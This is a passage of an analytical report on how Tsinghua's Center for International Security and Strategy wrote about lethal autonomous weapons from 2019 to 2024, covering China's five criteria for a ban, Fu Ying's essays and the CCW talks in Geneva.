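# Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy on autonomous weapons and the UN weapons talks, 2019 to 2024

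## The Geneva talks, China's official position and the Tsinghua center

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) is a research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister and former chair of the national legislature's foreign affairs committee, founded it in 2018 and became its chair. From 2019 to 2024, the center's members published essays, research papers and dialogue reports on artificial intelligence in war. During those years, governments debated in Geneva whether to ban or restrict lethal autonomous weapons systems, diplomats' term for weapons that select and attack targets without further human action.

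Fu Ying's essays for general readers discuss, among other things, whether a total ban could work. Chen Qi, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua, and Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at the center, wrote academic papers with colleagues, including an interview study of the coalitions in Geneva. Xiao Qian, the deputy director, worked on the center's unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington.

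Tsinghua is a state university, and Fu Ying's career gives the center closer ties to Chinese diplomacy than most academics have. But CISS does not speak for the Chinese government, and its members' publications do not commit Beijing to anything. China's diplomats set out the official position in papers and statements, most of which they delivered in a single UN forum.

### The Convention and its expert group

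The Geneva talks take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to deal with weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a framework whose detailed rules are in five protocols, each for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 states parties, according to Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The parties last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

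Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts. Its members are national delegations, but UN bodies, the Red Cross and campaigners also attend. The group cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who decide what it should do next. The parties meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. The group's 2023 mandate, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Nature" here means legal force, so delegations were to write down what the rules might contain and leave open whether those rules would form a treaty. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a "rolling text" and revised it over successive sessions.

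The group and the parties both decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. Supporters of the rule point out that it keeps the major military powers in the talks, and that a treaty without the states that build these weapons would mainly bind states that do not. But the rule makes the work slow and the results weak. In *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war institute at the US military academy, Gerald Mako calls the rule an effective veto and finds that states cut back ambitious proposals until nobody objects.

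Delegations have disagreed over how to define the weapons, how much human control is enough, and whether to write a treaty or voluntary rules. The definition would determine which weapons any rule covers. Nearly all delegations favor human control, which partly hides their differences over it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate called human control important and added that each state should choose its own forms and methods. Austria's delegate said that humans must always remain in control and asked for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

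Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new legal restrictions because existing law already applies in full. The United States also prefers voluntary guidelines. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that want a binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

### China's statements from 2016 to 2022

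China supported a treaty early. Its December 2016 position paper backed "a legally binding protocol on issues related to the use of LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapons systems) and took the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons as its model. Elsa Kania quotes the paper in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018). The choice of model is significant because states agreed the laser protocol in 1995, before any army had put such weapons into general service, and banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development.

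In April 2018 China made two moves within a few days that are hard to reconcile. In its second position paper, China dropped its support for a protocol, asked for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms", and warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede AI technology. It also described lethal autonomous weapons by five demanding characteristics. Then, on April 13, the Chinese delegation announced that it wished to negotiate a new protocol "to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons systems". Campaigners in the room noted that the delegation stressed the ban would be limited to use. Under such a ban, a state could still research, build, test and stockpile the weapons. Kania reports that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms.

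The next major paper, from December 2021, covered military AI in general. Ambassador Li Song presented it at the convention's Sixth Review Conference. According to the South China Morning Post, Li said China opposed using AI "to seek absolute military superiority", and the paper argued that regulation would build trust between countries and help prevent an arms race. It called on states to comply with humanitarian law and observe ethical norms.

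China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), written for the expert group's July session, is the fullest statement of its position. China proposed sorting autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable categories, prohibiting the first and regulating the second. It argued that a general prohibition might undermine legitimate defense, because a weapon that is autonomous at some links of the "killing chain", the sequence from observing a target to attacking it, does not necessarily have indiscriminate effects.

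In 2022, China repeated its five characteristics from 2018 in almost the same words, but used them to describe only the unacceptable weapons and said that the wider definition remained open for discussion. In 2018, it had used them to describe lethal autonomous weapons as such, so a weapon without them fell outside the subject.

### The five criteria

The first criterion is lethality, by which China means a sufficient lethal payload. A reconnaissance drone doesn't meet it, even if it flies autonomously. Software that picks targets for a separate weapon seems not to meet it either, since China wanted the talks to focus on platforms that carry their own lethal payload.

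The second, autonomy, is the absence of human intervention and control "during the entire process" of a task. Because of the word "entire", a weapon does not qualify as autonomous if an operator approves even one step, and it probably does not qualify if someone merely supervises it and can step in.

Impossibility of termination means that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A weapon with a working recall command or shutdown device falls outside the category.

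The fourth criterion, indiscriminate effect, covers a weapon that kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It would not cover a drone built to attack only armored vehicles, even if the drone often mistook buses for tanks. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, so using a weapon that met the criterion would be unlawful even without a new treaty. A treaty would therefore add little on this point.

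The last characteristic, self-evolution, means that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations. Software that engineers freeze before deployment cannot do this. It is also unclear whose expectations count, the designer's or the commander's. China itself invited "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

Few weapons would meet all of these criteria at once. Many delegations would call a drone autonomous if it circled over a battlefield, found a vehicle with its own sensors and dived on it without human approval. Such a drone is lethal, but its crew may be able to call it back, it looks for vehicles of a certain kind, and its software stays the same in flight. Any one of these three facts would put it outside the category. The criteria also include features that commanders have good reason to avoid, since a weapon that its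 own side can neither stop nor predict endangers that side too. Kania thought it unlikely that the Chinese military would field such a weapon, given its command culture of centralized control.

The wording makes it less clear than most accounts suggest whether a weapon must have all five characteristics before China would ban it. In one paragraph of the 2022 paper, China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five. In the next, it said that weapons with "all of the five characteristics" clearly pose grave humanitarian risks, and that states could work toward a legal instrument to prohibit "such weapons systems". Read strictly, this makes the five together sufficient for a ban but does not rule out banning a weapon that has only four. The open-ended list does not resolve this either, because a sixth characteristic could widen the category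 if it were an alternative to the others, or narrow it if it were an additional requirement.

Still, China proposed prohibiting only weapons with all five characteristics, and did so in a paper that argues against general prohibitions. The cumulative reading is therefore the natural one. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, which uses the same reading, China kept to this threshold through the 2025 sessions.

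Weapons in the second category, acceptable weapons, may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, people must be able to suspend them at any time, and they must comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality (attack only military targets, and do not cause civilian harm excessive to the military gain). Under the cumulative reading, some weapons fit neither category. For example, the proposed ban would not cover a weapon that nobody can recall after launch but that distinguishes its targets well and does not learn, because it lacks two of the five characteristics. It would also fail the test for acceptable weapons, because nobody can suspend it. China did not say what should happen to such a weapon. It left each state to decide on measures for acceptable weapons "based on their own national situation", which is close to what Russia said about human control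 in 2026.

### The critics and the delegates' reply

Critics concluded early on that the ban would not require China to give up anything. Kania argued that prohibiting weapons with these five features could be symbolic, and that it would implicitly legitimize every autonomous weapon without them. Her best evidence is a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defines an AI weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. That class is far broader than the one China described in Geneva, which suggests that the diplomats did not take their definition from the military's ordinary usage. Kania also suggested that China may have wanted to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose publics care more about the issue, while keeping its own options open.

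The Lieber Institute analysis reaches a similar view eight years later. It argues that the threshold leaves out many capabilities China is developing, some of which could break the law of war in practice, for instance by failing to tell civilians from combatants in a crowded place. Mako adds that if a weapon operates mostly on its own and a human has only "appropriate" involvement, it becomes hard to establish who is responsible for an unlawful attack. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires China to review whether new weapons are legal, but China reveals very little about how it does so. Mako observes that other major powers are not much more open.

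Both analyses rely on wording and weapons programs as evidence of motive, and neither can show that China drew up the criteria to protect those programs. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, offer an explanation that depends less on intent. They agree that China supports a legal ban while promoting a narrow understanding of the weapons, but they trace this ambivalence to competing domestic practices in the economy, science and technology, defense and diplomacy. If they are right, China's position may not follow a single plan.

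Chinese delegates to the expert group told researchers they disagreed that the definition was narrow. They thought technology was moving so fast that weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the criteria describe nothing real, and the laser protocol shows that states can outlaw a weapon before armies rely on it. But it does not answer the other criticism, that even if such weapons appear, the ban would miss the less extreme ones that armies are already building, which most of the Geneva talks are about.

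### Where the talks and China's position stand

China's support for a treaty remains conditional. Its delegation told the UN General Assembly in October 2024 that states need to negotiate a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe" (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons*, 2024). The delegation called the CCW the most appropriate forum, said that weapons should remain under human control, and hoped for early consensus on definition, characterization and scope. A year later, it said explicitly that states should seek agreement on characterization and scope before they negotiate a treaty (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025).

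This condition is hard to meet because the CCW works by consensus. Any party, including China, can block agreement on the definition, and as long as one does, the conditions are not ripe. China can therefore support a treaty in principle without saying when it would sign one. In November 2025, 156 states backed a General Assembly resolution urging completion of the work. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW parties later that month, supports further discussion in the expert group and does not call for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

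On September 4, 2026, the expert group adopted its final report by consensus. In den Bosch told the United Nations preparatory meeting that the agreed elements include a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons systems and a requirement of human control and judgment. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. China welcomed the report. One of its two preconditions, an agreed characterization, now seemed at least partly met, but its delegate did not say the time for a treaty had come. China expected the review conference to reach "a mutually acceptable mandate for next step work" through negotiations based on consensus.

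Seven other states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted more and proposed negotiating a protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a draft mandate with a 2028 deadline. On October 29 a General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

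The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on November 16 and ran past its scheduled end into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed during the final night. A clear majority had backed a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. By about two in the morning, the draft said "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which already left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three both had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

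Løvold attributes the resistance to Russia and the United States and does not mention China. The outcome is compatible with everything China had asked for in September. The work stays in the CCW and proceeds by consensus, and no state has accepted a date for a treaty. All the parties will have to agree to turn the instrument into a binding protocol later.

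## Fu Ying's essays of 2019 and 2020

In April 2019 Fu Ying published an article on AI and international relations in the Quarterly Journal of International Politics, a Chinese academic journal. The English edition, CISS's *Some Thoughts and Analyses on How AI Will Impact International Relations* (2020), is the first of the center's research reports. It is about how AI will affect the international order by changing how power is distributed among states and the norms they follow.

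Fu confined her argument to AI as it then existed, which depends on computing power, algorithms and large amounts of data. She wanted to keep possible future capabilities out of the discussion, according to the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019). China's diplomats, by contrast, used a criterion of self-evolution, which describes a weapon that develops beyond human expectations, and they defended their definition by pointing to what technology might soon produce.

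Fu held that a technological lead in AI would quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. If so, a state that gives up AI weapons while its rivals keep them takes a serious risk, which fits her later doubt that states would agree to a ban. But she saw "a great deal of uncertainty" about the extent and forms of AI's effect on war. She warned that responses made without a view of the whole could become "a new Maginot line", a reference to the costly French border fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

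On norms, the center proposed six principles: well-being, security, sharing, peace, rule of law and cooperation. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) credit Fu with leading work on a set of principles in 2019 that included the idea that AI should be safe, secure and controllable. The center admitted that its six principles were still vague and abstract, and wanted to work with foreign experts to refine them into something everyone could accept. Its talks with Brookings, which began in October 2019, were one way to do this.

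### The remarks beside Kissinger and Schmidt

On November 21, 2019, Fu spoke at the New Economy Forum in Beijing on a panel with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Kissinger worried that AI could end the age of reason that began with the Enlightenment. Fu called this a powerful argument, then raised the more immediate question of whether China and the United States would face the technology together or as enemies.

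Fu (2019) published the remarks a month later in *Understanding the AI Challenge to Humanity*. She recalled that the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises that threatened all of humanity before they learned self-restraint, and asked whether "bigger crises" were necessary this time. She also said that rules for AI are urgent because an AI product needs governing as soon as people start to use it, while legislators usually wait until society agrees on a problem. The Chinese government's policy was to encourage the industry while giving it general guidelines. A state-appointed committee had written eight principles, and the government planned to test them in 20 pilot zones by 2023.

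Fu spent much of the rest defending China's intentions. She thought Americans feared Chinese dominance partly because they had misread China's 2017 plan for AI, which aims to make the country a major innovation center, not the only one. She pointed to 4,000 AI papers that Chinese and American researchers had co-written in five years. She argued that separation would hurt both sides because American companies lead in semiconductors while China has the largest user market.

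Fu did not mention weapons there or in the notes the center posted the following spring, Fu (2020), *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言*. She came closest when she asked whether each country would use the technology "to undermine, even hurt, the other side". China-US Focus reported that in 2025 she recalled another remark from the 2019 meeting, that if the two countries cooperated, "we'll find a way to keep AI under control". That remark is in neither published version, so it may come from the discussion afterwards.

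### The argument in Noema

Fu may have left weapons out because of a confidentiality agreement. A month before the panel, she had helped lead the first round of the talks with Brookings on military AI, which both sides had agreed to keep confidential. They did so until December 17, 2020, when *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) appeared in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which had helped to organize the talks. It pairs separate essays by Fu and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings.

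Fu begins with a proposal by some experts and scholars to ban all development of weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously, because machines should not hold power over human life. She does not dispute the moral claim, but she argues that states will find it hard to agree on "a total ban on AI weapons", that any negotiations will take a long time, and that militarization is "all but inevitable" at the current pace of development. She concludes that it may be "more viable" to require the development of AI weapons to follow existing international law, while countries work together to prevent the risks.

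This argument shifts between narrower and broader subjects. Fu first describes a ban on weapons that kill people autonomously. The ban she calls hard to reach covers AI weapons in general, and militarization is broader still, since it includes using AI to read satellite images or schedule repairs. Even if armies are certain to adopt AI, they could still give up one use of it. Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, yet most of their governments accept the ban on lasers designed to blind people.

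But her forecast about the negotiations has held up. Six years later, the parties in Geneva could not even agree to keep the word "negotiate" in their mandate. In *'Machine warfare is coming'*, Yang reports that Robin Geiss, the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who lectured at Tsinghua, similarly thought a major global convention unlikely in the short term.

Fu then gives technical reasons for concern. She argues that defects in AI may prevent an attacker from limiting the range of a strike, which could cause excessive harm to civilians and escalate the conflict. She also argues that the weapons should distinguish military from civilian targets and avoid excessive damage, and she is not sure that existing AI can ensure either.

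Fu is next concerned about the data used in machine learning. A great deal is required, and nobody can yet keep all bias out of it. An adversary could also contaminate it on purpose. In Fu's example, one country corrupts the data another uses to train its reconnaissance systems. The systems then deliver false information, and leaders misjudge the situation and deploy forces without good reason.

Fu calls cooperation between humans and machines the "ultimate challenge". None of the main approaches to AI reproduces human intuition, emotion, responsibility or values, whether the software learns by trial and error, learns from data or follows rules written by people. The machines also lack common sense, and people often cannot tell how a machine reached a result. Fu fears that these weaknesses will make battlefield clashes more dangerous and could escalate an international crisis.

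In these last two cases, a human may make every decision to fire. A commander who orders a strike on the advice of a corrupted system is formally in full control. China's five criteria do not cover such systems, and the Geneva talks deal with them only marginally, if at all.

To limit damage, Fu appeals to the UN Charter, under which a state may use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. She writes that force in self-defense must match the seriousness of the attack. This test differs from the proportionality rule in the Geneva debate, which weighs the civilian harm from a particular attack against its military gain. A country could keep its overall response moderate and still kill far too many civilians in one strike. CISS (2020) records that Li Bin, the Tsinghua professor who led the Chinese research team, referred to both bodies of law and wanted designers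 to build their basic norms into the weapons.

Fu writes that states need to determine a "threshold for human involvement" because AI weapons can hardly tell which attacks are necessary, appropriate and balanced. She does not say where the threshold should be, so it might require a person to approve each target, or only to supervise several weapons and be able to stop them. Delegations in Geneva could agree with her that a threshold is needed and still disagree about where to set it.

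Her proposals on training data are more detailed. She says armies should collect data in compliance with international law, gather a minimum amount, label it accurately and watch for contamination. Such rules would apply long before anyone launches a weapon, an advantage over rules that apply only in battle. But armies have good reasons to keep training data secret, and Fu suggests no way for one state to check another's.

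As one remedy, Fu writes that countries should prohibit decision aids "that are not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would forbid every AI system that advises a commander, because by her own account AI cannot accurately reflect human responsibility. Such a ban is hard to reconcile with her premise that militarization is almost unavoidable. She probably meant something weaker, such as a ban on systems that ignore the risks of the actions they recommend, but she gives no definition.

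The day after the essay appeared, Fu used the same premise at a Tsinghua forum to argue for urgency. She said that states had agreed on rules for nuclear weapons too late and had neglected cybersecurity early on, and she hoped they would agree on AI weapons before the technology got ahead of them. She proposed an international committee of researchers, officials and policy specialists, modeled on the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear arms. The center's summary presents the "inevitable weaponization of AI technology" as fact. In the transcript Zheng quotes in *China-US relations*, a South China Morning Post article, Fu is a little more cautious and attributes the view to "experts". In Noema she had said nearly the same thing in her own voice.

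### The five-level scale and a loitering munition

The Chinese participants also proposed grading weapons by their autonomy. Fu's example has five levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. She argues that clear levels would make it easier to identify the role of humans and ensure that they keep it.

Fu does not define the levels, but the last four names match those in the standard engineering scale for self-driving cars. A partially automated car steers and changes speed by itself, but a person has to watch it all the time. A conditionally automated car does not need watching, but a person has to take over when it signals. A highly automated car needs nobody to take over within set conditions, such as a mapped district, and a fully automated one needs no driver anywhere. Fu does not mention the car scale, so its definitions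 are only a plausible way to read her levels.

A loitering munition is a small armed aircraft that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. One such munition might search for radar vehicles with its own sensors, choose one and dive on it without the operator's approval, though the operator can call it back until the last moments. Under the definitions used for cars, it is partially automated if the operator has to watch it throughout the flight, conditionally automated if the operator can look away but has to step in when alerted, and highly automated if the recall command is only a precaution. The aircraft is the same in all three cases, and the level depends on the operator's duties. A rule based on the scale could therefore specify those duties, for example by forbidding one person to launch more munitions than that person can watch.

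The table compares this munition with a version that nobody can recall after launch. It uses the natural reading of China's criteria, under which the ban applies only to weapons that meet all five.

| Test | Operator can recall it | Nobody can recall it |
|---|---|---|
| Likely level on the scale | Partially, conditionally or highly automated | Highly automated |
| Lethal payload | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | No, if someone supervises | Probably |
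| Impossible to terminate | No | Yes |
| Attacks regardless of target | No | No |
| Learns beyond human expectations | No | No |
| Falls under China's proposed ban | No | No |
| Meets China's test for acceptable weapons | Probably, if it tells targets apart well | No |

China's ban would not cover either version, because the software looks for one kind of target and does not learn in flight. The munition's own government would then choose what measures to apply to the version with a recall command. A graded scale would cover both versions, since every weapon has some level of autonomy, and states could impose stricter duties at higher levels. But Fu's scale does not yet regulate any weapon, because she attaches no duties to its levels.

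The scale also measures only autonomy, so the level would not show whether the munition mistakes ambulances for radar trucks. And a single grade fits poorly when a weapon chooses its targets alone but depends on a person to call off the attack. China did not adopt the scale in its 2022 working paper but did invite more specific criteria for autonomy.

### Her doubt about a ban and Beijing's support for one

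Fu's doubt is consistent with her government's call for a ban in April 2018, because the two bans are different. She doubted that states would agree to stop developing weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously, while China proposed to ban only the use of fully autonomous ones. The weapons that meet all five criteria would be a small group at the top of her scale. If the loitering munition searched for soldiers instead of radar vehicles, it would fall under the ban she thought unrealistic but not under China's. China itself argued against a general prohibition in 2022.

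But Fu avoids the conflict partly by leaving out China's proposal. She attributes the idea of a ban to "experts and scholars" and does not tell her American readers that Beijing had asked for its own version. Her prediction that negotiations would be slow also applies to China's version, because any new protocol in Geneva needs the same consensus. She advises starting from existing law and opening official talks between Washington and Beijing, a different route from a new protocol. This is closer to Russia's position that existing law is enough, although she wants to add a threshold for human involvement and rules for data.

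Other Chinese specialists shared her doubt. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, whose secretary-general took part in the project with Brookings, wrote in 2019 that countries could no more be kept from using AI than from using electricity. It thought an agreement to control algorithms was unlikely while relations between the major powers were so poor.

Chinese officials have sometimes used broader language than China's Geneva papers do. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked the Security Council to "ensure that autonomous machine killing does not occur", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Taken literally, this would cover the version of the munition that hunts soldiers, so Fu's doubt and the official statement would concern the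 same weapons. But Zhang's appeal was general and included no definition. China worded its Geneva papers for a possible treaty, so they are a better guide to what it would accept.

### Fu's later role and influence

Fu's essays contain no experiments, interviews or case studies, and she names no sources for her technical claims in Noema. The essays are good evidence of what a former senior diplomat chose to tell foreign readers and of what the Chinese participants proposed in talks she helped to lead. She knows those talks first-hand but has an interest in presenting them well, and she called the project a success at the Tsinghua forum. The essays are weak evidence of what the Chinese military plans or what the government would sign.

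Her views can also be hard to separate from the state's. Near the end of the Noema essay, she says China is "ready to work with" the United States and other countries on rules for AI. Xi Jinping had used almost the same wording in a message to a conference in 2018. Readers can't tell from her wording whether she is expressing a hope or passing on the government's position.

Fu's later role suggests that Beijing trusts her as an intermediary. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. The association's website does not name Fu, but Singer and colleagues find that she appears closely connected to it and count her among its builders. At an event in Paris that month, she said that China had chosen a network over a single institute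 so that everyone could take part, and that it had the government's support, according to CISS's *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025). Singer and colleagues consider the association's claims of official backing credible, although its exact relationship with the government is unclear.

None of this shows that she shaped China's position on weapons. The association deals with dangers from the most advanced AI models and mainly represents China abroad. China's diplomats presented the five characteristics and called for a ban in April 2018, seven months before the center opened.

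Fu has continued to write about AI weapons in much the same way. In *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, an essay from late 2025 or after, she recalls the panel with Kissinger and criticizes the US administration for showing little willingness to work with China on AI governance. She praises the Brookings project for its work on embedding humanitarian law in AI weapons and prohibiting attacks on nuclear power plants and large dams. She also lists China's position papers of December 2021 and November 2022 on military AI and AI ethics, but not the July 2022 working paper in which China proposed its ban.

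## Research papers by Chen Qi, Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng write about many of the same topics as Fu Ying, but as academics, with full footnotes. From 2020 to 2023 they wrote a series of papers with several co-authors, mostly in Chinese. Almost all of these are based on other scholars' research, official documents and public statements. Only a January 2023 report is based on fieldwork in Geneva.

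### The security dilemma

In 2020 Chen and Zhu published an article in the magazine People's Tribune on why AI worries people who study international security. CISS's *Uncertainties* (2020), an English text with nearly the same title, starts from the view that AI is still "weak", meaning that each system can do only a specific task. Fu had also limited her argument to existing AI. In 2023 Chen and Zhu returned to an idea from the People's Tribune article, that a country may attack an enemy's sensors or try to deceive them if it fears the enemy's AI could find its nuclear missiles. That would help protect the missiles but also make the country harder to predict in a crisis.

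Zhu reasons similarly in *The Challenges of AI Militarization and US-China Cooperation in Response* (2021), which the center published a day after Ambassador Li Song presented China's paper on military AI. Zhu uses the theory of the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe and arm in turn. The dilemma worsens when states acquire offensive weapons or misjudge each other's intentions.

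Zhu thinks AI is making this worse between China and the United States, partly because it shortens the time commanders have to decide. He cites a war game by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the two countries deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia, lost control of a crisis and ended up in a local war. The other three causes he gives are American policies. He says the United States puts AI on nuclear-capable aircraft while promising that humans will decide on nuclear launches, misreads Chinese technology policy as a plan to overturn the international order, and cuts technological ties too hastily. For example, he says, it grounded Chinese-made drones when experts warned that few substitutes existed.

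Zhu describes only one side's fears, although a security dilemma involves two. He mentions no Chinese weapons program that might alarm Americans. He takes his example of restraint from China's report under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which Beijing describes its nuclear forces as absolutely safe and reliable. He accepts this assurance from Beijing about its own forces but does not accept similar assurances from the Pentagon.

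Zhu's proposals are more balanced. He wants restraint in developing and using AI weapons, official talks on military AI, and a joint glossary of terms, which is part of the center's dialogue with Brookings. He also notes that scholars who propose controls on AI weapons generally want to prohibit self-evolving machines that attack people on their own. He does not point out that self-evolution is also one of China's five criteria.

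### Four views of the danger

*International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) surveys the wider research and sorts the existing arguments into four views, without offering a theory of its own.

Some scholars expect an arms race in which states compete more on the quality of their software than on the number of their weapons. No state can be sure how much advantage a rival's AI will bring, so each has reason to assume the worst and field systems it has not properly tested. Azerbaijan's success with drones against Armenia in 2020 may also encourage other countries to buy them.

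Another group is mainly concerned with crises. Like Fu, they worry about corrupted data, and they also worry that leaders who trust their machines too much may threaten force too readily. The gravest case involves nuclear deterrence, which depends on a country keeping enough missiles safe to strike back after an attack. If AI helps an enemy find those missiles, the country may decide that it has to fire first or lose them. Some experts expect the opposite effect, because better surveillance could help rivals read each other's intentions and verify agreements.

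Writers on great-power rivalry fear that China and the United States will divide the world into two technological blocs. Critics answer that the two countries depend on each other too much to separate without significant losses. One study of scientific publications found that American scientific output would fall sharply if the United States cut its research ties with China.

The remaining view is that people overestimate these dangers because armies adopt AI slowly. In the authors' American example, applying to use new software takes two weeks, but sharing the data needed for approval takes six months, and getting other departments to let the software run on their platforms takes another six months to a year. These delays reflect peacetime habits, as the authors acknowledge, and are a poor guide to how fast an army would move in a war.

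The authors do not choose between the four views. They expect the dispute to continue because most participants argue from security theory and few have done empirical research.

### Three routes to rules and the landmine precedent

Zhu, Feng and colleagues also describe three ways in which international rules might develop. One is arms control, in which major powers would restrain themselves and each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually did with nuclear weapons. One such scheme would permit defensive autonomous weapons and prohibit offensive ones. Since no weapon is purely defensive, the distinction would depend on a weapon's range, how much ammunition it carries and how autonomous it is.

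Technical communities could also set limits by refusing to build certain systems. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, and Google decided not to sign a new contract. But the authors expect other engineers to work for armies because of nationalism and money.

Campaigners want a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Seven organizations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012. Several of its leaders had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, and they hoped to repeat that success. The authors doubt they can because of the nature of autonomous weapons.

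A treaty can clearly define a landmine, but delegations dispute what a lethal autonomous weapon is, so campaigners cannot tell governments exactly which technology to give up. Autonomous weapons are also expected to offer far more military advantage than mines, which gives governments more reason to resist giving them up. Campaigners against mines had casualty figures and photographs of wounded civilians, while nobody had clear evidence that autonomous weapons had caused a humanitarian disaster.

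The problem of definition is the most convincing of these points, since it occupied the Geneva talks for years. The lack of victims is less decisive, because states agreed to ban blinding lasers before they had claimed any victims. The January 2023 report calls the protocol on blinding lasers a victory of moral politics over power politics, but warns against taking it as a reason to expect a complete ban on autonomous weapons. The protocol covers only one use of lasers, and armies may still use powerful ones against satellites, for example. It is therefore a precedent for a narrow ban, which is what China has proposed.

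Zhu and Su (2023), in *Trends and New Developments in the Global Security Governance of AI*, add that a ban on military AI seems to lack public support. The poll they cite does not support this claim for autonomous weapons. In 28 countries, 61 percent of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 21.5 percent supported them. Opposition was 55 percent in the United States and 42 percent in China. Campaigners may still lack supporters who care enough to pressure their governments, but this kind of poll does not measure that.

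### A strike near a dam

Zhu, Feng and colleagues expect no single route to dominate soon, so they suggest that governments negotiate over concrete situations. In their example, an AI-enabled weapon attacks troops stationed near a dam. The troops are a military target, but the attack could break the dam and flood people downstream.

States could agree on a rule protecting dams without first defining an autonomous weapon. The rule would apply whether or not a person had approved the target or could recall the weapon. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, already forbids most attacks on dams that would cause severe civilian losses. China is a party to the protocol and the United States is not, so a new agreement between them would change US obligations more than China's.

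Verification would be harder. A state could corrupt an enemy's data or label its own military sites as civilian to protect them from attack. The authors ask how anyone could check for these practices if an agreement banned them, and leave the question to other researchers and to governments.

### The interviews in Geneva

Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *The Coalition Politics of "Human Control" in the Global Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, drew on 21 interviews with members of national delegations, their own observation of six sessions of the expert group, and papers by its participants. None of the three listed Tsinghua as an employer or university. Qiao-Franco taught at Radboud University in the Netherlands and worked on a Danish research project about autonomous weapons. Su was an engineering undergraduate at Chang'an University. Zhu, a former postdoctoral fellow at the center,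 had moved to Qiyuan Laboratory, although the center described him as an invited expert two months later.

They compare two groups of states. The United States at first spoke of human "judgment" rather than human control, and held that no fixed standard of judgment suits every situation. It submitted a joint paper with Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan in 2021, and South Korea joined them in 2022 to propose voluntary "good practices". This US-led group argues that fully autonomous lethal weapons do not exist yet, that people control today's weapons, and that better technology will reduce the remaining risks.

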